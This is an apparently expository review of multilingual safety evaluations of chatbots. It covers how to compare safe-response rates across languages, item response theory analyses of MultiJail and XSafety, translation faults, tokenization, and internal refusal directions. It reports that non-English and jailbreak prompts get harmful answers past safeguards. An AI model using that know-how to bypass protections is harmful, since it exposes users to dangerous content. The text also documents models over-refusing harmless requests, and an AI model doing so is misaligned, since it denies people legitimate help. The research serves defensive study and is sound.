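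Native speakers are the best check available, although they make mistakes too, and the uneven comprehension scores for GPT-4o mini show that agreement between two annotators doesn't guarantee a sensible coding rule. Checking a sample need not be expensive. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 per graded answer, so three annotators for each of their 1,500 answers would cost about $900.

### When models learn the language

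A safety rate is hard to interpret without a comprehension rate, both in English and in the other language. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, checked for incomprehension in their test of 61 configurations. Comparing the two rates matters most when a new model understands a language better than its predecessor did.

Akinode and colleagues tested one such pair of models, Grok 3 and its successor Grok 4.3, on 343 requests written for African settings. In Amharic, deflections fell from 50% to 27%, while refusals rose from 37% to 54% and harmful answers from 13% to 18%. In English, harmful answers fell from 39% to 24%. The newer model did better overall, but better comprehension seems to have exposed some unsafe behavior in Amharic. The evidence is weak because GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, agreed with native speakers on only 57% of the Amharic ones.

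In *Disentangling Language Effects*, small models gave fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages than in English, but the unsafe response rate of four commercial models, which understood more of the requests, rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. The commercial models differ from the small ones in many other ways, so comprehension may not fully explain the difference. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found a related pattern in moderation systems. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi, so the gap between languages widened.

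Better understanding doesn't have to make a model more dangerous. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the African-language requests, models deflected fewer of them, yet the average unsafe response rate of six models fell by 1 to 8 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash also understood Yoruba well and still refused most harmful requests in it. But nobody can tell in advance whether better understanding will make a particular model more or less safe, so developers need to repeat the safety test in each language whenever a new version understands it better.

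## How can robustness be compared fairly across languages?

No single number shows which of two models is more robust across languages. One model can have the better average while the other does better in its worst language, and a model can come close to its English score in every language because its English score is poor. Researchers therefore have to decide what they mean by fair before they rank models, and give every model the same requests, the same number of tries and the same grading. Even then, they can't tell from a percentage whether a failure comes from the model, the language or a bad translation.

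### Four summaries of the same results

Take an invented chatbot that answers safely 98% of the time in English, which has 1,500 million speakers in this example. It answers safely 90% of the time in a language with 250 million speakers and 70% of the time in one with 50 million. Four common summaries of these results express different ideas of fairness:

| Summary | Result | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|
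| Speaker-weighted average | 0.96 | Every speaker counts the same |
| Equal average | 0.86 | Every language counts the same |
| Worst case | 0.70 | The worst-served language has priority |
| Difference from English | 8 and 28 points | No language should lag behind English |

The speaker-weighted average is (1,500 × 0.98 + 250 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.70) / 1,800, or about 0.96. It is high because five out of six people in the example speak English.

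*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) combines the two averages in one formula. A language with n speakers gets a weight proportional to n raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the speaker-weighted average, and a power of 0 gives the equally weighted average. A power of 0.5, which weights each language by the square root of its number of speakers, gives 0.93 in the example.

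The choice of weights affects which improvements seem worthwhile. Raising the safe rate in the smallest language from 70% to 90% adds only 0.6 points to the speaker-weighted average, while raising the English rate from 98% to 99% adds 0.8 points. With equal weights, the first improvement adds 6.7 points and the second adds 0.3.

Blasi and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied their formula to tasks such as translation and question answering. Weighting languages by number of speakers gave priority to Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which existing technology already serves fairly well. Weighting all languages equally favored those with very few speakers, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Intermediate weights favored languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology.

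Speaker numbers are only a rough guide to how many people would benefit, because many who speak Yoruba at home may use a chatbot in English. A single score per language can also hide differences among its speakers. Blasi and colleagues found that a question-answering system was about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya.

Measures of equality have a different weakness, because a model can do well on them by being equally bad in every language. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's error across languages. For example, a chatbot that gave harmful answers to half of all requests in each language would meet that definition.

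*GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark for language technology, reports the two averages along with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if all languages have the same score and close to 1 if only one of many languages scores above 0. For safety, it depends on whether researchers use the safe or the unsafe rates. In the invented example, the safe rates (98%, 90% and 70%) have a Gini coefficient of 0.07, which makes the languages look almost equal. The unsafe rates (2%, 10% and 30%) have a coefficient of 0.44, although they describe the same results.

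### Choosing between two models

If one model is at least as safe as another in every language, it is the better choice whether we compare averages that weight languages equally, averages that weight them unequally, or worst cases. Often, though, each model is ahead in some languages. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) found that researchers then usually weight languages equally without saying why, and found nobody who used unequal weights, presumably because they are hard to justify.

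Choudhury and Deshpande argue that choosing a multilingual model by its average score across languages conflicts with the purpose of such models, which is largely to help languages with little data. An average lets gains in well-served languages make up for losses in the others. They prefer the model with the best score in its worst language and, if two models tie, the one that does better in its second-worst language, and so on. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the people who are worst off. Choudhury and Deshpande consider equal accuracy across languages a good long-term goal but not a good rule for choosing a model, because it could favor one that is less accurate overall.

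Their other argument is that a developer who doesn't know which languages people will use can treat the worst-case score as a guaranteed minimum. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst language, so no set of weights can produce an average below that score. The guarantee covers only the languages in the test, and only users who stick to one of them. An attacker who tries several languages can succeed more often than in the worst single language, as the 2023 test of GPT-4 in four low-resource languages showed.

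The worst-case rule can lead to bad choices when used alone. A model that is safe 71% of the time in all three languages would rank above the chatbot in the example, even though it would respond unsafely in English 29% of the time instead of 2%.

The worst-case score is also more sensitive to chance than an average. If a model's true safe rate is 90% in each of ten languages, and researchers send 100 requests in each, the lowest of the ten results will be about 85% on average. Testing more languages lowers the expected minimum further, so worst-case scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, since the test itself may be faulty.

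### Four old models, several winners

A test of four models from 2023 shows how much the choice of summary statistic can matter. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a benchmark with 2,800 requests in each of ten languages. Yong and colleagues later converted the results to safe rates and added each model's worst case. Meta's Llama-2 has no results for Arabic and Bengali because Wang and colleagues considered those languages unsupported. The table gives safe rates in percent. The last three columns are calculated from the same results, and the gap is the English rate minus the average for the other languages.

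| Model | Average | Worst case | Average, eight shared languages | Worst case, eight shared languages | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 | 87.8 | 79.0 | 14.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2 | 77.53 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 9.0 |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 | 78.9 | 36.8 | 27.4 |

ChatGPT had the best average, but Google's PaLM-2 had the best worst case and the smallest gap to English. PaLM-2's gap was small partly because it did poorly in English, where 10.3% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.0% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was safer than PaLM-2 in eight of the ten languages.

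Llama-2's published average is 8 points higher than Vicuna's, but it leaves out two languages. Vicuna is slightly ahead in the eight languages for which both have results. ChatGPT's lowest score was in Bengali, one of the omitted languages, so its worst score over those eight rises above PaLM-2's. If a benchmark skips unsupported languages, a developer can raise a model's score by declaring its weakest languages unsupported. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models only on shared languages and listing the missing ones separately.

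Grading adds some uncertainty. ChatGPT judged the answers after a program had translated them into English. Two people checked 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama-2 in eight languages. In that sample, ChatGPT's unsafe response rate was 8.4 points higher in other languages than in English by the automatic ratings, and 6.2 points higher by the human ratings. The sample did not include Bengali, the language on which the worst-case comparison between ChatGPT and PaLM-2 depends.

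### Separating the model, the language and the request

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. Their example is a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No sample size would make that comparison fair. Safety tests often differ in the number of tries they allow. If each try independently has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one.

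Even under identical conditions, a failure rate combines several causes of failure. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. Two students who each get 70% on different exams may not be equally able, because one exam may have been harder. Item response theory estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on who answered which question correctly. Zhang and colleagues treated models as the students and safe answers as the correct ones.

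The data come from their MultiJail test, described earlier. Its 61 configurations, which are versions of 16 models, gave about 1.9 million responses in ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded them. The probability that a model answers a request safely in a given language is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes 95%. The other symbols have these meanings:

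- θ is the model's basic level of safety.
- δ is how much safer the model is in this language than θ would suggest. A negative value means that it is less safe.
- β is how hard the request is to answer safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes requests in general, for all models.
- τ is how much harder this particular request becomes in this language, beyond the general effect γ.
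- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Suppose that α = 1, θ = 1, δ = 0 and β = −2. In English, the part in square brackets is 1 − (−2) = 3, so the model answers safely 95% of the time. In a language where γ = 0.2 and, for this request, τ = 0.6, the bracketed part is 1 − (−2 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 2.2, and the safe rate falls to 90%. With γ alone, the rate would be 94%, so most of the drop is specific to this request.

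The same γ and τ lower the safe rate more for a less safe model. When θ is −1, the rate falls from 73% in English to 55% in the other language, a loss of 18 points, compared with 5 points when θ is 1. A larger gap to English therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a special problem with the language.

Finding which term caused a failure requires comparing many answers. If nearly all models do worse on nearly all requests in Swahili, γ is high for Swahili. If only one model does worse, that model has a low δ. If most models fail on one request in Swahili but handle it well in English, that request has a high τ.

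Collecting more answers cannot settle the values of γ and τ, because adding 0.5 to γ and subtracting 0.5 from every τ in the same language leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor requests, whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and assumed that τ is close to zero for them. For the other requests, they assumed that most values of τ are small and a few may be large.

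### Models that do worst in English

The most surprising result is that 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. They are all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek, and two of Anthropic's five Claude configurations. If all ten languages were equally safe, about six configurations would do worst in English by chance. But configurations of the same model behave alike, so the 22 are far from independent. Counting only one configuration per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English.

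The difference is large for Grok: across its 16 configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of that gap comes from the versions that answer without reasoning step by step first, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions had rates of 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's reversal matters less in practice because only about 3% of its answers across the ten languages were unsafe.

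Misunderstanding explains little of Grok's reversal. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers in which Grok had not understood the language, and it flagged about 2% of the answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Without these answers, the unsafe response rate was still 6 to 10 points higher in English than in the other three languages. The check was lenient, because it counted any engagement with the content as understanding. But for misunderstanding to explain the whole difference between English and Bengali, Grok would have had to misunderstand about 44% of the Bengali requests and answer all of those harmlessly, and GPT-4.1 mini flagged fewer than 1% of the Bengali answers.

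When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on part of XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English. This confirms the pattern less strongly than the matching count suggests, because eight of the Grok configurations no longer did worst in English and eight GPT configurations now did. With only about 308 requests per language, each asked once, chance can easily determine which of the ten languages comes last.

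People wrote MultiJail's requests in English, and a request may work best in the language it was written in. XSafety helps answer this objection because 13 of its 14 categories come from a Chinese collection, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as English-written too. Professional translators corrected its machine translations in two rounds. A reversal that also appears with these requests is unlikely to come only from English authorship. When Wang and colleagues used XSafety in 2023, all four of their models were safest in English, so the benchmark doesn't by itself produce the newer result.

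Zhang and colleagues can't explain the reversal, but they suggest that companies may have trained their models to balance helpfulness and safety in different ways. Averaged over all 61 configurations, safety was lowest in English among the ten languages, although many GPT configurations were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

### Mistranslations in MultiJail

Translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, and squaring this gives the effect of about 1% reported earlier. A few requests can still have serious translation faults when the correlation is this weak. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Together these made up 11% of the translations, even though native speakers had produced them and others had checked a sample.

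The worst translations tend to have high values of τ, which averaged 0.58 for translations rated poor or unintelligible and 0.13 for good ones. Six of the 50 largest values belonged to bad translations, about three times as many as expected by chance. When translated into Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and "drugs" became "medicine". In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

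These errors make the requests look less harmful, so models are less likely to refuse them. The higher τ then reflects a flaw in the test and does not necessarily mean that speakers of the language are less protected.

A single request can also distort the results for a category of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest values of τ are concentrated in physical harms, with theft at the top. Among the 100 largest values, those for theft average 4.02, but the hot-wiring request accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries. Without those eight, the average would be about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. The request also has a high τ in languages where nobody reported a mistranslation. This may be because "hot-wire" suggests theft more clearly in English than its translations do.

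Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 perfectly translated requests with very high values of τ. In 12 of them, the speakers found something that might not carry over to another culture, such as a reference to the FBI or American social security numbers. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

The English originals also have problems. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card details. A model gets the same credit for refusing this question as for refusing a dangerous request, so the test can reward overcaution.

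### How far to trust the method

The estimates of τ depend on the anchors, which Zhang and colleagues chose with their own rule because standard methods failed. In a simulation where half of the requests became harder in other languages and none became easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. In a more realistic mixture with the same share of changed requests, 27% were faulty. The method may therefore attribute too much of the problem to γ and too little to τ if many requests become harder and few become easier. The reversal in English doesn't depend on the anchors, because it also appears in the raw rates of unsafe responses.

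Using English as the baseline also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the baseline. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations, but the list of the 100 largest values of τ changed with the baseline, and any two lists shared only about 55 entries on average. A developer could use such a list to find requests worth checking, but should not treat the exact order as meaningful.

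The formula also assumes that α, which measures how well a request separates safer models from less safe ones, is the same in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested a similar assumption on 102 models that solved translated math problems in 11 languages. They compared how the problems ranked in each language by difficulty and by α, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and unrelated rankings would score about 0.09. The score was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for α. If the same is true of safety requests, which it may not be, some of what looks like a high τ may be a difference in α.

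The simpler percentages are good enough for some purposes. Within each language, ranking models by unsafe response rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by θ + δ, as expected when every model receives the same requests. Item response theory is more useful for finding the source of a problem or predicting missing results. When Zhang and colleagues withheld all the results for one language, the method still predicted them fairly well. It gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Leaving out τ made no difference, since nobody can estimate request-specific gaps in a language without data from it.

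The judge also affects comparisons between companies. GPT-4o mini's unsafe response rate was 6.6% when GPT-5.2 graded a sample of its answers and 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. One Grok configuration's rate was 28.8% with GPT-5.2 and 32.7% with Claude. Grok is clearly less safe on these requests with either judge, but differences of two or three points between models from other companies may not be real.

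It is unclear whether open models, which anyone can download, show the same reversal. Zhang and colleagues say they tested only closed models, but they included DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, compared English and Korean in 14 models. With plain harmful requests, five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, on average, while five open models, including one from DeepSeek, complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. DeepSeek therefore appears less safe in English in Zhang and colleagues' study but less safe in Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*, though the studies used different requests and possibly different versions of the model. At least one open model may do worst in English, since *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that AfriqueQwen's unsafe compliance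 was most notable in English.

The wording of the requests can also change the result. When Lee and colleagues used elaborate prompts meant to bypass safeguards, most models, including most of the open ones, gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. Prompt writers had refined many of these attacks in English on American models, and translation may have made them less effective. Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. A lower rate of unsafe responses can therefore result from attacks that translate badly or from general overcaution, as well as from better protection.

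### What a sound comparison must report

A reader needs enough detail to tell what caused a difference between languages and whether another way of adding up the results would change the ranking. For a chatbot, that includes:

- **Requests:** the language in which people first wrote them, who translated them, how native speakers rated the translations, and whether the result holds without the faulty ones.
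- **Conditions:** the exact model version, its settings, the number of tries, and whether one harmful answer in several tries counts as a failure.
- **Grading:** the definition of an unsafe answer and the judge's error rate in each language, not only in English.
- **Results:** the unsafe response rate for each language and model, including English, with margins of error, the comprehension rate and the refusal rate for harmless requests.
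- **Summary:** the idea of fairness behind it, any weights, and the languages that a model does not support.

Studies of classifiers should likewise report accuracy before and after an attack, the attack success rate, the limits on the edits, and the share of altered texts that people would still label the same way. Nobody has found an exact way to convert limits on edits from one script to another, so human ratings of how much the meaning changed are probably the best common standard.

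Many tests are too small to reliably detect the differences they report. Researchers need about 430 separate requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between safe rates of 95% and 90%. Using the same requests in every language can lower that number, but MultiJail has only 315. Asking each request several times makes the estimate for that request more precise, which is especially useful in low-resource languages, where models' answers vary more from one try to the next. But researchers still need more requests, because they can learn little from ten answers to one request about how the model would handle a different one.

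Choudhury and Deshpande recommend publishing several rankings, each based on a different idea of fairness. This takes almost no extra work once the results for each language are available. If the same model comes first in all of them, the choice of ranking doesn't matter. If not, a company choosing a chatbot for Bengali speakers can ignore the overall rankings and look at the Bengali results.

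## Why does safety training in English not carry over fully?

Safety training probably works less well in low-resource languages because models learn those languages from very little text. Tokenizers that split some scripts into many pieces may add to the problem, and some harms are specific to one culture. Researchers disagree about whether the model fails to detect that a request is harmful, or detects the harm and still does not refuse. Tests on small open models suggest that both happen.

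### Equal training, unequal results

An obvious explanation is that most safety examples are in English. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Language Barrier* by training Meta's Llama 2 on the same safety examples translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. If the imbalance were the only cause, this should have closed the safety gap between languages.

They first trained the model to imitate safe answers, then trained it further with a reward model, a program that scores answers the way human raters would. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The table shows harmful answers as a percentage of all answers that were either harmful or refusals:

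| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After imitating safe answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After further training with the reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Safety training widened the gap between high- and low-resource languages from 3 points to between 12 and 21 points. It made the model safer in both groups, but much more so in high-resource languages. The reward model also did worse in low-resource languages. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance. Training on examples in a single low-resource language didn't help either, even in low-resource languages.

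These percentages leave out irrelevant answers, which were common. Meta's chat version gave relevant answers to 90.8% of requests in high-resource languages and only 36.8% in low-resource ones. When all requests are counted, the gap reverses, with harmful answers to roughly 32% of requests in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. As with Aya 101 in Yoruba, the model seems safer in low-resource languages only because it often fails to follow the request.

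Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably begins in the main training phase, when the model sees little text in these languages. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. A program translated the safety examples and probably made more mistakes in languages such as Igbo and Kamba, so the examples may have been equal in number but not in quality. In the one direct test, they started from a version of Llama 2 with extra training on multilingual text. The harmful share after safety training was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed the same.

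The amount of web text in a language doesn't fully explain how often models refuse harmful requests in it. In the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 2 refused 70.3% of harmful requests and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 32.5%, although the models are of similar size. Llama also refused more often in Greek (75%) than in Japanese (57%), which has far more digital text. The developers' choices clearly matter too, though outsiders can't tell which choices caused the difference.

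### Words in fragments

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, before a model processes it. It takes the tokens from a fixed list of strings that were frequent in a sample of text. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in another script can take many. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers, reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses 1.3 tokens per word in English and 1.7 in German. GPT-2, from 2019, used 7.5 per word in Hindi. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) examined a newer tokenizer, from the Qwen3 family, in 111 languages and found that Hindi still needs over four times as many tokens as English for the same content.

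A language's script predicts this fragmentation better than its resource level does. Hindi does far worse than many languages that have less data but use Latin letters. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes one cause. Some tokenizers first cut text into chunks using a rule that doesn't count the vowel signs of scripts such as Devanagari as letters, so it splits words in the middle. Developers can easily think the problem is a shortage of data and collect more text, which doesn't fix the rule.

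It is less clear that fragmentation weakens safety. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes, only as a hypothesis, that a model has trouble connecting a fragmented word to the concepts it learned to refuse. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, measured how well two models internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. The models tended to do worse in languages with more fragmentation, but nine languages were too few to separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of having little data. Qwen2.5 splits both Hindi and Amharic into slightly more than five tokens per word of the English original, yet it distinguished the requests well in Hindi and barely better than chance in Amharic.

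The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues report also suggest that fragmentation is not the main cause. On average, their three models refused 46% of harmful requests in Swahili and Yoruba, which use Latin letters, and 43% in the four low-resource languages with other scripts.

*IndicSafe* found no evidence of a simpler problem, that tokenizers lack the characters of some scripts. Two multilingual tokenizers processed every prompt in 12 South Asian languages without producing an unknown token. But the chatbots in the study don't use those tokenizers, and a tokenizer that covers every character can still split words into many pieces.

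### Harms that English lists leave out

Recognizing some harmful answers requires local knowledge. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which an open model from OpenAI, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for humans. A developer working from English examples is unlikely to think of these products, and a model trained without information about them is unlikely to give a warning.

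Cultural differences explain less of the gap when the harm is familiar. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* used pairs of literally translated and culturally adapted requests to measure how much of the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English also appears in the other language. Less than 10% of the signal remained in nearly every combination of model and language, and cultural adaptation changed that share by at most about 3 percentage points. The loss therefore came almost entirely from the change of language. However, the adapted requests still describe harms from an English list, so the comparison doesn't cover harms missing from such lists.

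### Recognizing harm without refusing

When a chatbot answers a harmful request in Swahili, the answer doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize the harm. Aziz and colleagues looked for evidence in the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using machine translations of the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

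A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, its internal state is a list of several thousand numbers. Let h(x) be the state at a chosen layer when the model has read the last token of request x. Aziz and colleagues averaged the states for harmful requests to get μ_H and those for harmless requests to get μ_N. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

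v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

where the division sets the length of v to 1. The harmfulness score of a request is the projection of its state on that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v.

The score measures how far the state lies along the line from the average harmless request toward the average harmful one. Aziz and colleagues calculated v from only the ten high-resource languages, then used it to score requests in the other 13.

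They used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above chance. The models' internal states therefore contained information about harmfulness even in languages where the models usually answered harmful requests.

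However, harmful requests had lower scores in low-resource languages. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that a model refuses any request with a score above 6:

| | Scores of harmless requests | Scores of harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Low-resource language | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 7 | 1 of 3 |

In the low-resource language, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But the model answers two of the three harmful requests, because their scores don't reach 6. Lowering the threshold to 3 would fix this without making the model refuse any harmless request. If the lowest harmful score were 1.5 instead of 4, one of the nine pairs of harmful and harmless requests would be in the wrong order. The AUC would then be 8/9, or 0.89, and no threshold would sort all six requests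 correctly.

Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, but changing their internal state affects refusal as the example suggests. Refusals become rarer when researchers remove the direction and more common when they add it, which is evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. Lower-resource languages needed a larger addition before refusals peaked, as expected if their scores start out lower.

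The models refused about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones. A simple downward shift in scores doesn't explain this, because it should lead to fewer refusals. Much of the increase comes from Yoruba, but the rate is still 6.5% without it. The automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, tended to count too many answers as refusals, which may account for part of the increase. The rest suggests that the models also confuse harmful and harmless requests more often in these languages.

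### Resetting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues then tried to repair the models without retraining them. They combined the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages, which gave ten scores for each request instead of one. They trained a small classifier on these scores and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the method pushes the model's internal state toward refusal. Otherwise, it removes the direction, so the model is less likely to refuse by mistake.

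They measured success by refusal selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0. CAST and AdaSteer are two earlier methods that also adjust a model's internal state, and they received the same data. The table shows averages over the three models and six low-resource languages:

| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Selectivity |
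|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
| Calibrated classifier | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

Of the three methods, only the calibrated classifier beat leaving the models unchanged. The models also did about as well as before on a general knowledge test. But selectivity in high-resource languages is about 87, so the classifier closed only about two-fifths of the gap. If a badly placed threshold were the only problem, resetting it should have closed nearly all of the gap.

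The 64 target-language examples helped Llama most. With a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 for Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 for Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 for Llama. Adding the 64 examples raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5 and Qwen's and Gemma's by about 4 points each.

Harmful requests still got through for different reasons in different models. For Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94% of these requests harmless, so the method didn't push the model toward refusal. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68% of them harmful, but the model answered despite the push. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. A better threshold could therefore help Gemma but would do little for most of Qwen's failures.

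The method also worked on IndoSafety, the test written for Indonesia. Across two varieties of Indonesian and three regional languages, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 6–16%, depending on the model, to 60–89%. The classifier missed only 2–3% of requests about regionally sensitive topics. This is further evidence that cultural content isn't the main obstacle, at least when local people have written down what is harmful. However, IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so Aziz and colleagues compared its harmful requests with translated everyday instructions, which are easy to distinguish from harmful ones.

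### Do harmful and harmless requests overlap?

A rival explanation is that the model represents harmful and harmless requests too similarly when they aren't in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that the direction associated with refusal is roughly the same in 14 languages, but that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. It measures separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English scored between 0.31 and 0.50 in three models, while German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba scored between 0.20 and 0.32.

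Overlap would explain why some requests fall on the wrong side of any threshold. But the silhouette scores don't predict refusals well. In two of the three models, Yoruba had a higher score than German, although all three models refused harmful requests far more reliably in German.

Ifebi and colleagues find support for both explanations in *Minionese*, their study of 18 languages. They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless versions of similar length and structure, so that a classifier couldn't rely on those features to tell them apart. In the top three of their four resource tiers, a simple classifier could recognize harmful requests from the model's internal state, with an AUC of at least 0.85. Some of these languages still had high failure rates, as the account by Aziz and colleagues predicts. In the lowest tier, the signal deteriorated, and in two languages the AUC fell to nearly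 0.5 in the later layers. There the models seem not to have recovered enough of the request's meaning to recognize the harm.

Balani and Panda challenge Aziz and colleagues more directly, arguing that the high AUC values come from using harmless requests that are too easy to tell from harmful ones. Most of the harmless requests in the 23-language test are ordinary instructions unrelated to danger. A model could separate these from harmful requests by alarming words alone, without detecting what the person wants. In Balani and Panda's own easy test, which uses the same kinds of request, even the length of a request alone gave an AUC of 0.69.

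They therefore trained a classifier on a model's internal states in English and tested it in nine other languages, once with easy harmless requests and once with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. These are some of the AUC values for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Easy harmless requests | Dangerous-sounding harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
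| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern. Translation errors probably don't explain all of it. The translations into Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well on an automatic measure of quality, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by 0.04 or less in the other two. The easy and hard tests also use different harmful requests, so the comparison isn't perfect.

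These results weaken the claim that the models detect harm in low-resource languages. The models may only detect that a topic sounds dangerous. The results also suggest that the calibrated classifier would refuse more than 12.7% of harmless requests if those requests sounded dangerous, though no one has tested this.

But Balani and Panda trained their classifier only on English, so its AUC could be low because the information is missing or because the model represents harmfulness in Swahili along a different direction. Ifebi and colleagues found signs of the latter. The angle between the harmfulness directions in English and in another language was 40 to 65 degrees for languages in their best-resourced tier and 85 to 90 degrees for those in the lowest. At 90 degrees, a score based on the English direction carries no information about harmfulness in the other language.

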